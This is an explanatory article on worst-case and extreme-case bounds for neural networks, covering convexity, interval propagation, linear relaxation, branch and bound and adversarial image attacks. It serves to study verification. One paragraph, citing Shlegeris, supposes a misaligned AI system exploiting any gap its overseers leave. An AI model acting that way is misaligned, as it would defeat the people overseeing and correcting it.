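# Worst-case and extreme-case bounds on neural networks, and which conclusions they support

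## What does a bound from extreme cases say about a network?

A worst-case bound on a neural network is an upper or lower limit on the network's worst behaviour over a stated set of inputs. Researchers use bounds because there are far too many inputs to try. Even a small greyscale image, 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^1888 forms. So researchers analyse extreme cases instead: the corners of the input set, the most damaging input that a search can find, or the largest value that some unexplained part of the network could contribute. This usually gives an inequality rather than the exact worst case. Whether an inequality is good enough depends on the question, and even a loose bound can sometimes settle it.

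For this purpose, a network is a function from one list of numbers to another. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which the network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. The standard choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Once training has fixed the weights, anyone who has them can compute the output for any one input, but it is hard to know something about all the inputs at once.

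### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Read its output as an amount of harm. The worst-case value of a network is the largest value that the chosen measure of harm or error takes over the stated input set, and here a short argument finds it exactly. For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. With a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, the sum a + b is 2·x1, so f is the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None of these can exceed 2 on the square, and the input (1, 0) gives exactly 2. The worst-case value is 2. (Every point with x1 = 1 reaches it, as it happens.)

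Typical behaviour is the average or median of the same measure, and calculating it also requires a distribution over the inputs. Suppose both inputs are uniform and independent. The sum s = x1 + x2 has the triangular density (2 − |s|)/4 between −2 and 2, so the average of ReLU(s) is the integral of s(2 − s)/4 from 0 to 2, which is 1/3. The difference x1 − x2 has the same distribution, so the second unit contributes another 1/3. The average of f is therefore 2/3, a third of its maximum.

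The high quantiles lie between the average and the maximum. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses a quantile with a tolerance ρ, defined as the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the inputs. For f under uniform inputs, ρ = 0.5 gives the median, about 0.54, and ρ = 0.01 gives about 1.96. As ρ shrinks, the quantile never decreases, and it never exceeds the true maximum. The average does not correspond to any fixed ρ. Here it is above the median because a minority of inputs produce large outputs.

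The maximum depends only on which inputs are allowed, whereas the average and the quantiles also depend on how often each input occurs. If x1 were almost always close to −1, the average of f would be close to 0, but its maximum would still be 2.

The same distinction applies to how sharply a network's output changes with its input. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, over all pairs of inputs in the set. For f it is 2, because the output rises twice as fast as x1 wherever x1 is larger than |x2|, and it doesn't change faster anywhere else.

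### Bounds from above and bounds from below

Someone who could not do this algebra might draw inputs at random and keep the largest output. The result cannot exceed 2, because that is the largest output any real input produces. How close it gets is partly luck. Ten uniform draws include an output above 1.9 about 23 percent of the time, and a hundred draws about 93 percent. Sampling is an under-approximation, a calculation that examines only some real inputs and so never overstates the worst-case value. A deliberate search for bad inputs, which researchers call an attack, is also an under-approximation, but it looks for large outputs instead of drawing inputs at random.

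An over-approximation covers every behaviour the network can show and possibly some that it cannot, so it never understates the worst-case value but may overstate it. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) defines an over-approximation as any set that contains the reach set, which is the set of all outputs that the network can produce from the allowed inputs. For f, each ReLU unit alone can reach 2, so the total cannot exceed 4. This upper bound is correct, but it is twice the true maximum.

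A bound is tight if it is close to the true value and loose if it is far away. It is vacuous if it adds nothing to what everybody already knew, such as a bound of 100 percent on an error rate. A loose bound can still be correct, since any quantity that is at most 2 is also at most 4.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove properties of networks. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes only sound methods, but some of them are incomplete because they use over-approximation to save computing time. An incomplete verifier can fail to prove a property that is true.

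Throughout, these directions are for measures of harm, where larger is worse. They flip for accuracy or any other measure where larger is better. This causes a good deal of confusion, partly because researchers write the same property in both forms. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly, and every pixel may then change by at most a small amount, the perturbation radius (epsilon), often a fraction such as 8/255. Ren and colleagues consider the minimum lead of the right label over its closest rival across all allowed changes. Their verifier computes a lower bound on this minimum, and a positive result proves that no allowed change alters the label. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, reverse the sign by considering the lead of a wrong label over the right one, and their verifiers compute an upper bound on the maximum. A negative result for every wrong label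 proves the same thing.

The bounds reverse again when we measure accuracy over a whole test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves it will still classify correctly under every allowed perturbation. Attacked accuracy is the share on which a given attack fails to cause an error. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because a loose verifier fails to certify some safe inputs, while attacked accuracy is an upper bound because a weak attack fails on some unsafe ones. For one network that reads handwritten digits, Maleki and Adibi certified 36 percent of inputs with two verifiers in sequence and put the upper limit at 48 percent. Between 52 and 64 percent of inputs are therefore open to a successful attack, and the verifier now gives the upper end of the range.

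### When an inequality answers the question

People seldom want the worst-case value for its own sake. They want a qualitative conclusion, meaning a claim about a yes or no, an order or a direction of change, as opposed to an exact number. Such claims come in three kinds:

- a threshold claim, such as "f is never above 2.5";
- a ranking, such as "network A has a smaller worst-case value than network B";
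- a trend, such as "the worst-case value grows as designers add layers".

Rankings and trends are harder to support with bounds than threshold claims, because they compare several unknown values, each with its own slack. A threshold claim compares one unknown value with a fixed number. It is proved if an over-approximation of the value stays below the threshold, and refuted if any real input produces a value above it. Otherwise, the claim remains open.

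The small network shows all three outcomes. The crude bound of 4 proves "never above 5", although it is twice the true maximum. The input (0.8, 0) gives 1.6, so we can refute "never above 1.5" without finding the true maximum. "Never above 2.5" is true, but someone who has only the bound of 4 and a random sample that peaked at 1.97 can't settle it. Neither calculation contains an error, but 2.5 lies between the two values. Whether bounds settle a threshold claim depends less on how loose they are than on where the threshold lies relative to them.

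An over-approximated output region may extend outside the permitted region because the network breaks the property or only because of the approximation, and the over-approximation alone cannot distinguish the two. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this the "unknown dilemma" in *UR4NNV*. Their tool also builds under-approximations. It repeatedly follows randomly chosen branches of the ReLU units to construct a region inside the true reach set, and if any such region extends outside the permitted region, the property is false.

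If the tool finds no violation, it reports that the property holds "with" a confidence level, which is the share of randomly sampled outputs that fall within the combined regions it has built. This level is a useful measure of how thoroughly the tool has searched. But one bad input outside the sample would falsify the property, so the level is neither a proof nor the probability that the property is true, and the claim is still open under the threshold rule.

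### Why anyone asks for the maximum

There are good reasons to measure more than the average, although the average is easier to estimate than the maximum and is what customers notice in most products. Which other quantity to measure depends on the reason.

One reason to consider the worst case is that an adversary may choose the inputs. An adversary attacking f can set x1 = 1 and cause a harm of 2 every time, even though the average harm under uniform inputs is 2/3. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment), notes that users may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the developers had when they tested. The case for worst-case bounds is weaker when nobody is attacking. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts worst-case questions (whether a bad input exists nearby,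 and which one causes the largest loss) with the question of what proportion of nearby inputs are bad, and argues that in benign settings it is often enough to keep that proportion below an acceptable level. Robey and colleagues add that training against the worst case tends to reduce ordinary accuracy, because a few rare inputs determine the whole solution.

Another reason is that a single failure can do great harm. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. Training for good average performance may do little to control an event that rare, and even billions of sampled inputs might not contain one. Less dramatic failures matter when a model receives many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that fails once in a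 million queries and receives a million queries a day will produce about one harmful output daily. They also tested several language models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave one answer per request, always picking the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

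Strictly, though, this argument supports measuring the tail, not the maximum. Both groups set out to estimate a probability of harm, which requires assuming some distribution. The maximum is the right measure only when the harm is so grave that no frequency above zero is tolerable.

That distribution may be unknown, which is a further reason for caution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that assessors rarely know how inputs will vary in practice, and that the uniform or bell-shaped noise in most studies is only an illustration. They therefore consider the worst average over a family of distributions, and prove that it equals the worst case if the family includes every distribution. For f, one such distribution always draws x1 = 1, so its average is 2, the maximum of f. If nothing is known about the distribution, the worst average is therefore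 the maximum, but knowing enough to rule out such lopsided distributions can give a less severe result.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for considering the worst case and warns that people confuse them. The most serious confusion is between a situation in which something optimises against you and one in which a process merely might produce a bad result. A misaligned AI system would look for any gap its overseers had left, so closing only some of the gaps achieves little. The training procedure that produces the system, by contrast, adjusts weights to reduce error, not to cause harm. If a few of the networks it could find are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are, not on whether they exist.

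Other reasons on the list are not predictions. Cryptographers assume, without believing it, that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a scheme that is secure under this assumption is also secure under any easier one. A researcher may also concentrate on unlikely bad scenarios because effort makes the most difference there. Mary Phuong, whom the post credits, suggests asking separately when to expect things to go badly and when to work on bad cases without expecting them. The small network's worst-case value of 2 is a fact about f on the square. It does not determine how often outputs near 2 will occur, which depends on who or what picks the inputs.

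## When does checking only the extreme points settle every case?

Checking only the corners of a box of inputs finds a network's exact worst-case value, meaning its maximum over the box, if the network is convex or monotone there. In a box, each input has its own lower and upper limit, and a corner is a point where every input is at one of its limits. Most trained networks are neither convex nor monotone, but several methods recover part of the benefit by building networks in a special form or by cutting the box into pieces.

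### Convex networks peak at a corner

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. In symbols, f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b) for all inputs a and b and every λ between 0 and 1.

A convex function f on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. Any point x in the box is a weighted average of the corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. By convexity, f(x) is at most the same weighted average of the values of f at the corners. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one corner has a value as large as f(x).

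The small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is convex. ReLU is flat and then rises, so it bends only upwards, and a sum of such functions is also convex. At the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), f equals 2, 2, 0 and 0. The worst-case value is therefore 2, and finding it took no algebra specific to f. The cruder bound of 4 was loose because the first unit reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1).

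The argument covers the maximum but not the minimum. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, is 1 at both ends of [−1, 1] but reaches its minimum of 0 in the middle. The minimum of f does occur at a corner of the square, but convexity doesn't guarantee this.

General-purpose verifiers can fail to verify networks that the corner argument settles at once. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built classifiers in which the right label always scores 0. Each wrong label's score is a sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights, minus a constant large enough to keep the score below 0 at every corner. This score is convex, so it stays below 0 throughout the box and the label never changes. The researchers also placed the ReLUs' kinks at the centre of the box, which loosens the verifiers' approximations. On 22 such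 problems, with a limit of ten minutes each, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each proved 19 and Marabou proved 12. A fifth verifier, nnenum, did not support the networks' format. A short proof may therefore exist even when a verifier runs out of time.

Checking only the corners can also take a lot of computation, because the number of corners doubles with every added input. Twenty inputs give about a million. Troxell and colleagues limit the computation by letting the scores depend on only a chosen subset of the inputs.

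A designer can easily guarantee that a network is convex by making every weight after the first layer non-negative. Recognising convexity in a trained network is harder. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes a numerical check for a bounded region. The algorithm finds inputs at which exactly one unit switches on or off, then traces that unit's influence through the later layers to the output. If the influence is negative at any such point, the graph bends downwards there and the network is not convex. Convexity can also help with one part of a larger calculation, as in a worst-case proof for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models.

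### Monotone networks need only two corners

A function is non-decreasing if raising any input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. Every point in a box lies, input by input, between the corner where all inputs are lowest and the corner where all are highest. So a non-decreasing function's output at that point lies between its outputs at those two corners. Both corners are in the box, so these two outputs are the function's exact minimum and maximum over the box.

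Monotonicity is much more useful here than convexity, because two evaluations give both ends of the output range for any number of inputs. If the output falls as some input rises, the same argument works after replacing that input by its negative, provided that the direction is the same everywhere in the box. A designer can guarantee that the output never falls as any input rises by making all the weights non-negative and using activation functions that never decrease.

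The small network does not qualify. It never falls as x1 rises, but when x1 = 0 it equals |x2|, which falls and then rises as x2 rises.

### A peak between the corners

Both shortcuts fail for a network with one input and two units:

h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The function h is 0 at both ends and 1 at x = 0. It has the same units as |x|, but with negative weights, so its graph bends downwards.

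Corner values are still real outputs, so they can refute a threshold claim but can't prove one. Someone who checked h only at its two ends and concluded that it never exceeds 0.5 would be wrong, and those two values wouldn't reveal the mistake. Trained networks usually have weights of both signs, so without further evidence there's no reason to assume that their corner values bound their outputs.

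### Networks built as a difference of two monotone parts

A function that rises and then falls can be the difference of two functions that never fall. For example, h(x) equals min(x + 1, 1) − ReLU(x). The first term rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there. The second starts rising at x = 0, and because it is subtracted, h falls from that point on.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (October 2026) build whole networks this way in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*. They train two non-decreasing subnetworks and subtract the second from the first. For an upper bound, they evaluate the first subnetwork at the highest corner and the second at the lowest. For a lower bound, they swap the corners.

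The result is an over-approximation, because the first part can never exceed its value at the highest corner and the second can never drop below its value at the lowest. But no single input can be at both corners. For example, x − x is always 0 on [0, 1], but the upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1 and the lower bound is 0 − 1 = −1.

The way one splits the function determines how loose the bound is. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with the same hat shape as h, moved one unit to the right. One split gives bounds of −2 and 2, and a better one gives −1 and 1, while the true range is 0 to 1. No split gives a narrower interval than the better one, because the width is always at least the function's total variation, which is the sum of all its rises and falls along a path on which no input decreases. The hat rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the width is at least 2. The researchers also prove that some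 split always reaches this limit.

They make finding a good split part of the training instead of searching for one afterwards. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a weight β times the width of the interval around each training input. Each step needs three evaluations of the network, one for the prediction and two for the interval. The table gives results for a function of one input and for a simulated system of tanks. The width ratio is the width of the interval divided by the width of the range found by sampling. The sampled range is never wider than the true range, so the ratio is an upper bound on how loose the interval is. Accuracy is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions.

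| β | Width ratio, one-input function | Accuracy | Width ratio, tanks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.821 | 0.985 | 1.883 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 1.024 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 1.004 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.865 |

A small penalty removes nearly all the slack with almost no loss of accuracy. Once the slack is gone, a larger penalty can shrink the interval only by making the network's output vary less, which makes its predictions worse.

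On eight-layer networks for the one-input function, the new method's average ratio was 1.05. CROWN, a standard method that bounds each unit with straight lines, gave 1.26 on the same networks and took 256 times as long. Its refined version, α-CROWN, was tighter, at 1.002, but took 20,600 times as long. The new method does badly on shallow networks. In a separate test with two layers, its ratio was 5.9, compared with 1.08 for a method that propagates zonotopes (a kind of symmetric polytope) through the layers.

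The method's success is partly due to the architecture rather than the two-corner evaluation. Interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network unit by unit, returns the same bounds on these networks. Every unit in a non-decreasing subnetwork reaches its maximum at the same corner, so treating the units separately doesn't loosen the bounds. The two evaluations are about ten times faster than interval bound propagation, and the width of the bounds is easy to minimise in training. The experiments cover only regression, where the network predicts a number, not classification. The method also doesn't work on an existing ordinary network, so its owner would have to train a new one.

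### Why attacks on images end at corners

Attacks on ordinary image classifiers also tend to end up at corners, and the reason doesn't require the network to be convex. The loss measures the classifier's error on an image, and δ is the change to the image, with each coordinate between −ε and ε. For small changes, the loss is approximately its original value plus the sum of g_i·δ_i, where g_i is the slope of the loss in coordinate i. This sum is largest when δ_i is ε wherever the slope is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. The best change to a linear loss is therefore a corner of the perturbation box, and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeats this calculation in small steps, with new slopes each time.

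Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD to convergence against a network trained to resist attacks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and a perturbation radius of 8/255. Most of the resulting changes were at the limits of the box. They then designed an attack that searches only the corners. On 1,000 images it succeeded 48.0 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for 20 steps of PGD, even though PGD used the network's gradients and the corner attack used only its outputs.

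The difference is eight images, so the result shows that restricting the search to corners did little harm on this network, not that corners are better. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, PGD succeeded on 99.5 percent of images and the corner attack on 81.3 percent, with a radius of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap could come from searching only corners, from working without slopes, or from the limit of 10,000 queries per image, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

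Checking every corner is infeasible anyway. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, so its perturbation box has 2^3072 corners, or roughly 10^925. Moon and colleagues search a tiny part of this set by switching blocks of pixels between +ε and −ε. Even a complete check would not be a proof, because the real loss is only approximately linear and could peak inside the box, as h does.

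### Cutting the input set until corners are enough

A ReLU network is linear on any region in which no unit switches on or off, and a linear function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a vertex. So one can cut the input set along the boundaries where units switch and check the vertices of every piece.

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, work through the network layer by layer. They start with the vertices of the input set and apply the first layer's weights and biases to them. They look for edges along which some unit's value changes sign and add a new point where each edge crosses zero, along with the origin if it lies inside the shape. They then sort the points into pieces on which no unit changes sign, apply ReLU to each piece and pass the pieces to the next layer.

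Adding the points where a unit's input crosses zero reveals peaks between the ends of the interval. In h, the two units receive x and −x, so the ends of the interval become (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both inputs cross zero at x = 0, which adds the point (0, 0). After ReLU, the three points are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and their outputs are 0, 1 and 0. Without the middle point, the calculated maximum would have been 0 instead of 1.

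The researchers tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and slow. With a limit of 24 hours per network, the method reported that the property held for 43 networks and ran out of time on the other two. Two older tools that over-approximate the output finished on all 45 and reported a violation every time. An earlier solver, Reluplex, had already proved the property for 41 of the networks, so nearly all of the reported violations were false.

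Zago and colleagues also tried a simplified version that merges all the pieces after each layer into a single convex shape. In one network, this over-approximation was looser and took more computation than keeping the pieces separate. The network's five inputs gave 32 initial vertices. By the third layer, the split version had 2,502 vertices in 149 pieces, while the merged version had 313,286 in one.

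The split version is meant to be exact, but the published procedure can miss vertices because it looks for crossings only on the edges of the shape that enters the layer. For example, if a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1 is cut along its three central planes, one of the eight pieces has a vertex at (1, 0, 0). This point is in the middle of a face of the original cube, not on an edge, so the procedure would miss it and lose part of the piece. The missing part could contain the worst case, so a verdict of "holds" from this procedure is not a proof by itself. For ACAS Xu, the Reluplex results independently support most of the verdicts.

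The remedy is to track the faces as well as the edges. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) records every face of the shape and which faces touch. When vertices lie on both sides of a cut, the method can use this record to work out the complete structure of the new pieces before the next cut. The number of pieces can still grow quickly with the size of the network.

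### Attacks that change only a few pixels

Some attackers can change only a few pixels but can change each one by any amount. The set of images they can produce is not convex. If the limit is one pixel, an attacker can change the first pixel or the second, but the image halfway between those two results has changes in both.

For a linear function this doesn't matter, since it has the same maximum over any such set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes this hull. If the attacker may change t pixels, the hull consists of all images within the permitted range whose pixel changes add up to at most t, where each change is measured as a fraction of the distance from the pixel's original value to the limit it is moving towards.

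The exact extremes of a linear function over the hull are easy to compute by finding how far each pixel could push the function on its own and adding up the t largest pushes. In the paper's example, one unit computes 2·y1 − 3·y2 + 7·y3, every input lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker may change two inputs. The original value is 3.95, and changing y1, y2 or y3 alone could lower it by 1.4, 3 or 11.55. The two largest reductions give an exact minimum of 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. Letting all three inputs change gives −12.

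This seemingly small difference determines whether we can prove that the example network's output never becomes negative. When we carry both calculations through the rest of the network, the looser one gives a lower bound of −1 on the output and the tighter one gives 0.05, so only the tighter one proves it.

Keeping the limit on the fractions but dropping the permitted range gives a simpler set than the hull. With many pixels, the two sets have almost the same volume, but the minimum in the example drops to −19.15 over the simpler set. That set contains long spikes in which a single input moves twice as far as it really can, and a linear function reaches its extremes at the tips of these spikes, even though they take up almost no volume.

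Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the exact calculation to CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, and made it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks. The calculation achieved much less on its own when they tested it on eight networks against an attacker who could change any one pixel. On one network that reads handwritten digits, it certified 94 of the 97 robust images. On the three networks for clothing and colour photographs, it certified none, although between 61 and 83 images per network were robust. The bound was exact for linear functions of the input, but the verifier still had to replace the ReLUs inside the network with linear approximations, which lost too much precision.

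## Why do verifiers return a bound instead of the exact worst case?

Verifiers return a bound because no known method computes the exact worst case quickly for every network. Each ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input along, or off, when it outputs zero, so the number of on-off combinations an exact method may have to check doubles with every unit. Fast verifiers avoid going through the combinations by analysing something simpler that covers everything the network can do, which makes their bounds loose.

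### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are on, so it is then easy to maximise. The small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has only four on/off combinations, which give 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0, so we can check them all quickly.

A network with 65,000 units has 2^65,000 on/off combinations, a number with more than 19,000 digits. Many of them never occur, and a unit that stays on (or off) over the whole input set needs no separate cases. But there are often still far too many left to list.

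A cleverer method might skip most of them, but probably no method can do so for every network. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) credits the NP-hardness result to Katz and colleagues, who published the Reluplex solver in 2017.

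Computing the exact worst case is hard because networks can encode logic puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a formula built from AND, OR and NOT. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then NOT X is 1 − X, X AND Y is ReLU(X + Y − 1), and X OR Y is 1 − ReLU(1 − X − Y). Combining these pieces gives a network that computes the formula. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar encoding with step functions. The network's inputs could also be fractions between 0 and 1, so we add |2x − 1| to the output for every input x. Two ReLUs can compute this term, which equals 1 only if x is 0 or 1. With n variables, the total never exceeds n + 1, and it reaches n + 1 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast way to compute the worst-case value of every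 network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are the textbook example of an NP-hard problem.

Even approximating the worst case is hard. Wang and colleagues study networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and consider the task of computing both ends of the output range to within some tolerance. A tolerance of one half makes the task trivial, because 0.5 is an acceptable answer for both ends of any range. For every smaller tolerance, they prove that the task is at least as hard as the logic puzzles. So unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions, every fast verifier must give loose bounds on some networks.

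Complete verifiers do exist, but they can be slow. One common type gives each unit a switch t that must be 0 or 1. Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Relaxation*, list the constraints for a unit with input z and output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M·t, y ≤ M·(1 − t),

where M is larger than any value in the network. If t = 0, these force y = z, and if t = 1, they force y = 0. A solver then searches over the settings of all the switches. Allowing each switch to take any value between 0 and 1 makes the problem easy, but it also admits outputs that the real unit can't produce.

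### Interval bound propagation

The simplest fast method stores a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every number in the network. Suppose a unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias b. Its upper limit combines each positive weight with the upper limit of its input and each negative weight with the lower limit. The lower limit does the opposite:

u′ = (sum of w·u over positive weights) + (sum of w·l over negative weights) + b

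l′ = (sum of w·l over positive weights) + (sum of w·u over negative weights) + b

ReLU never decreases, so it turns the range from l′ to u′ into the range from max(0, l′) to max(0, u′).

In the small network, both inputs range from −1 to 1. The upper limit of x1 + x2 is 1 + 1 = 2, and its lower limit is −2. The upper limit of x1 − x2 is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2, and its lower limit is also −2. After ReLU, each hidden unit has the range 0 to 2. The output adds the two units, so its range is 0 to 4.

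This is the same crude bound of 4 as before. The method does not account for both hidden units depending on the same inputs, so it allows both to equal 2 at once, even though that would require x1 = 2.

Interval propagation finds the smallest interval containing the outputs of a single layer applied to a box. Papamichail and colleagues state that it also does this for networks, but that is false in general. For example, the outputs of f lie between 0 and 2, but interval propagation gives a wider interval.

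### Linear relaxation

CROWN and related methods keep the dependence on the inputs by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. On this range, ReLU bends upwards, so its graph lies below the line that joins its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

For the range −2 to 2, this is (z + 2)/2. Applying it to both units of the small network gives

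f ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, which could not happen in interval propagation because it had already replaced the formulas with ranges. Since x1 is at most 1, the upper bound is 3.

The remaining slack comes from the lines. At the input (1, 0), both units receive 1 and output 1, but the line gives 1.5 for each, so the total is 3 instead of 2.

Any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), but the choice of α affects how tight the bound on f is. With α = 1 for both units, the lower bound on f is 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. With α = 0 for both, the lower bound is 0, which is the true minimum of f. The α-CROWN method uses gradients to search for good slopes, much as training uses them to adjust weights. Since every choice of α in this range gives a valid bound, a poor search can only make the bound looser.

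In deeper networks, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. The lines depend on each unit's limits l and u, so the method first has to bound every unit in the earlier layers. Loose limits there make the lines steeper or higher than necessary, which loosens the bound on the output.

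Better lines would not lower the upper bound on f. The upper line and the ReLU graph enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph on this range. The point with z = 1 and y = 1.5 is in the triangle for both units, so 3 is the best upper bound any method can get by replacing each unit separately with a convex region. Papamichail and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Salman and colleagues that identified a limit of this kind for a family of popular verifiers. The study's experiments suggested that existing methods had already reached that limit. To do better, a method has to consider several units together or split the problem into cases.

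The claim "f is never above 2.5" is true, but interval propagation gives an upper bound of 4 and linear relaxation gives 3, so neither proves it.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem only where the fast bounds are too loose. For f, we can start by splitting on the first unit.

If the first unit is off, then f = ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 2. This is below 2.5, so the case is finished and there's no need to split it again. If the first unit is on, it contributes exactly x1 + x2. The line for the second unit then gives

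f ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

which reaches 3 at (1, 1). That is still too high, so we split this case on the second unit. With both units on, f = 2·x1, which is at most 2. With the second unit off, f = x1 + x2, which is also at most 2. Every case now has an upper bound of 2, and the input (1, 0) produces 2, so the worst-case value is exactly 2.

This took three final cases instead of four. Dropping finished cases early can save an enormous amount of work in a large network, but in the worst case the number of cases still doubles with every unit that can switch. A larger perturbation radius makes this worse because more units can switch and the lines are looser.

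β-CROWN, a widely used verifier of this type, combines the splitting with CROWN's lines. It handles a condition such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 by adding an adjustable penalty term to the bound, so the bounds for many cases can run in parallel on a graphics processor. Users normally set a time limit. A verifier that is complete in theory then stops with whatever bound it has, and a property that it could have settled in a week remains unsettled after a few minutes.

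### What interval arithmetic can never prove

Another way to get tight bounds is to choose a network that suits the verifier. Mirman and colleagues prove that this can't work completely for interval propagation, even for three points on a line.

The network should give a negative output at the points −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. The midpoints between neighbouring points are −1 and 1, so the strictest reasonable requirement is that each label holds up to, but not including, the midpoint. An ordinary network, h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), meets this requirement because it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside [−1, 1].

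Interval propagation can prove the label safe for only some of the ranges where it is safe. On the range −r to r, the true minimum of h is 1 − r, so the label is safe for every r below 1. Each ReLU has the range 0 to r, and interval propagation calculates the lower bound as if both could equal r at once. This gives 1 − 2r, which is positive only for r below 0.5. At r = 0.6, for example, the minimum is 0.4 but the bound is −0.2.

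A different network might do better than h, but no ReLU network of any shape or size can meet the demand in a way that interval propagation can fully prove. A network that meets the demand must equal 0 at both −1 and 1, because its output is continuous and changes sign there. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two such points, there is a range strictly between them on which the interval calculation includes that output. Here that output is 0, so interval propagation can't prove that the network is positive on this range, even though it is.

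Their result appears to contradict the interval universal approximation theorem. Wang and colleagues prove that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive tolerance, there is a network whose interval bounds on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true range. For the hat function and a tolerance of 0.01, such a network's calculated lower bound on the interval from −r to r is at least 1 − r − 0.01, which is positive for every r below 0.99.

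The two theorems are compatible because only one of them lets the choice of network depend on the radius. For every radius below 1, some network has an interval proof that works up to that radius, but no single network has interval proofs for all radii below 1. This limitation matters only very close to the midpoint, so it doesn't affect someone who needs a proof only up to 0.99.

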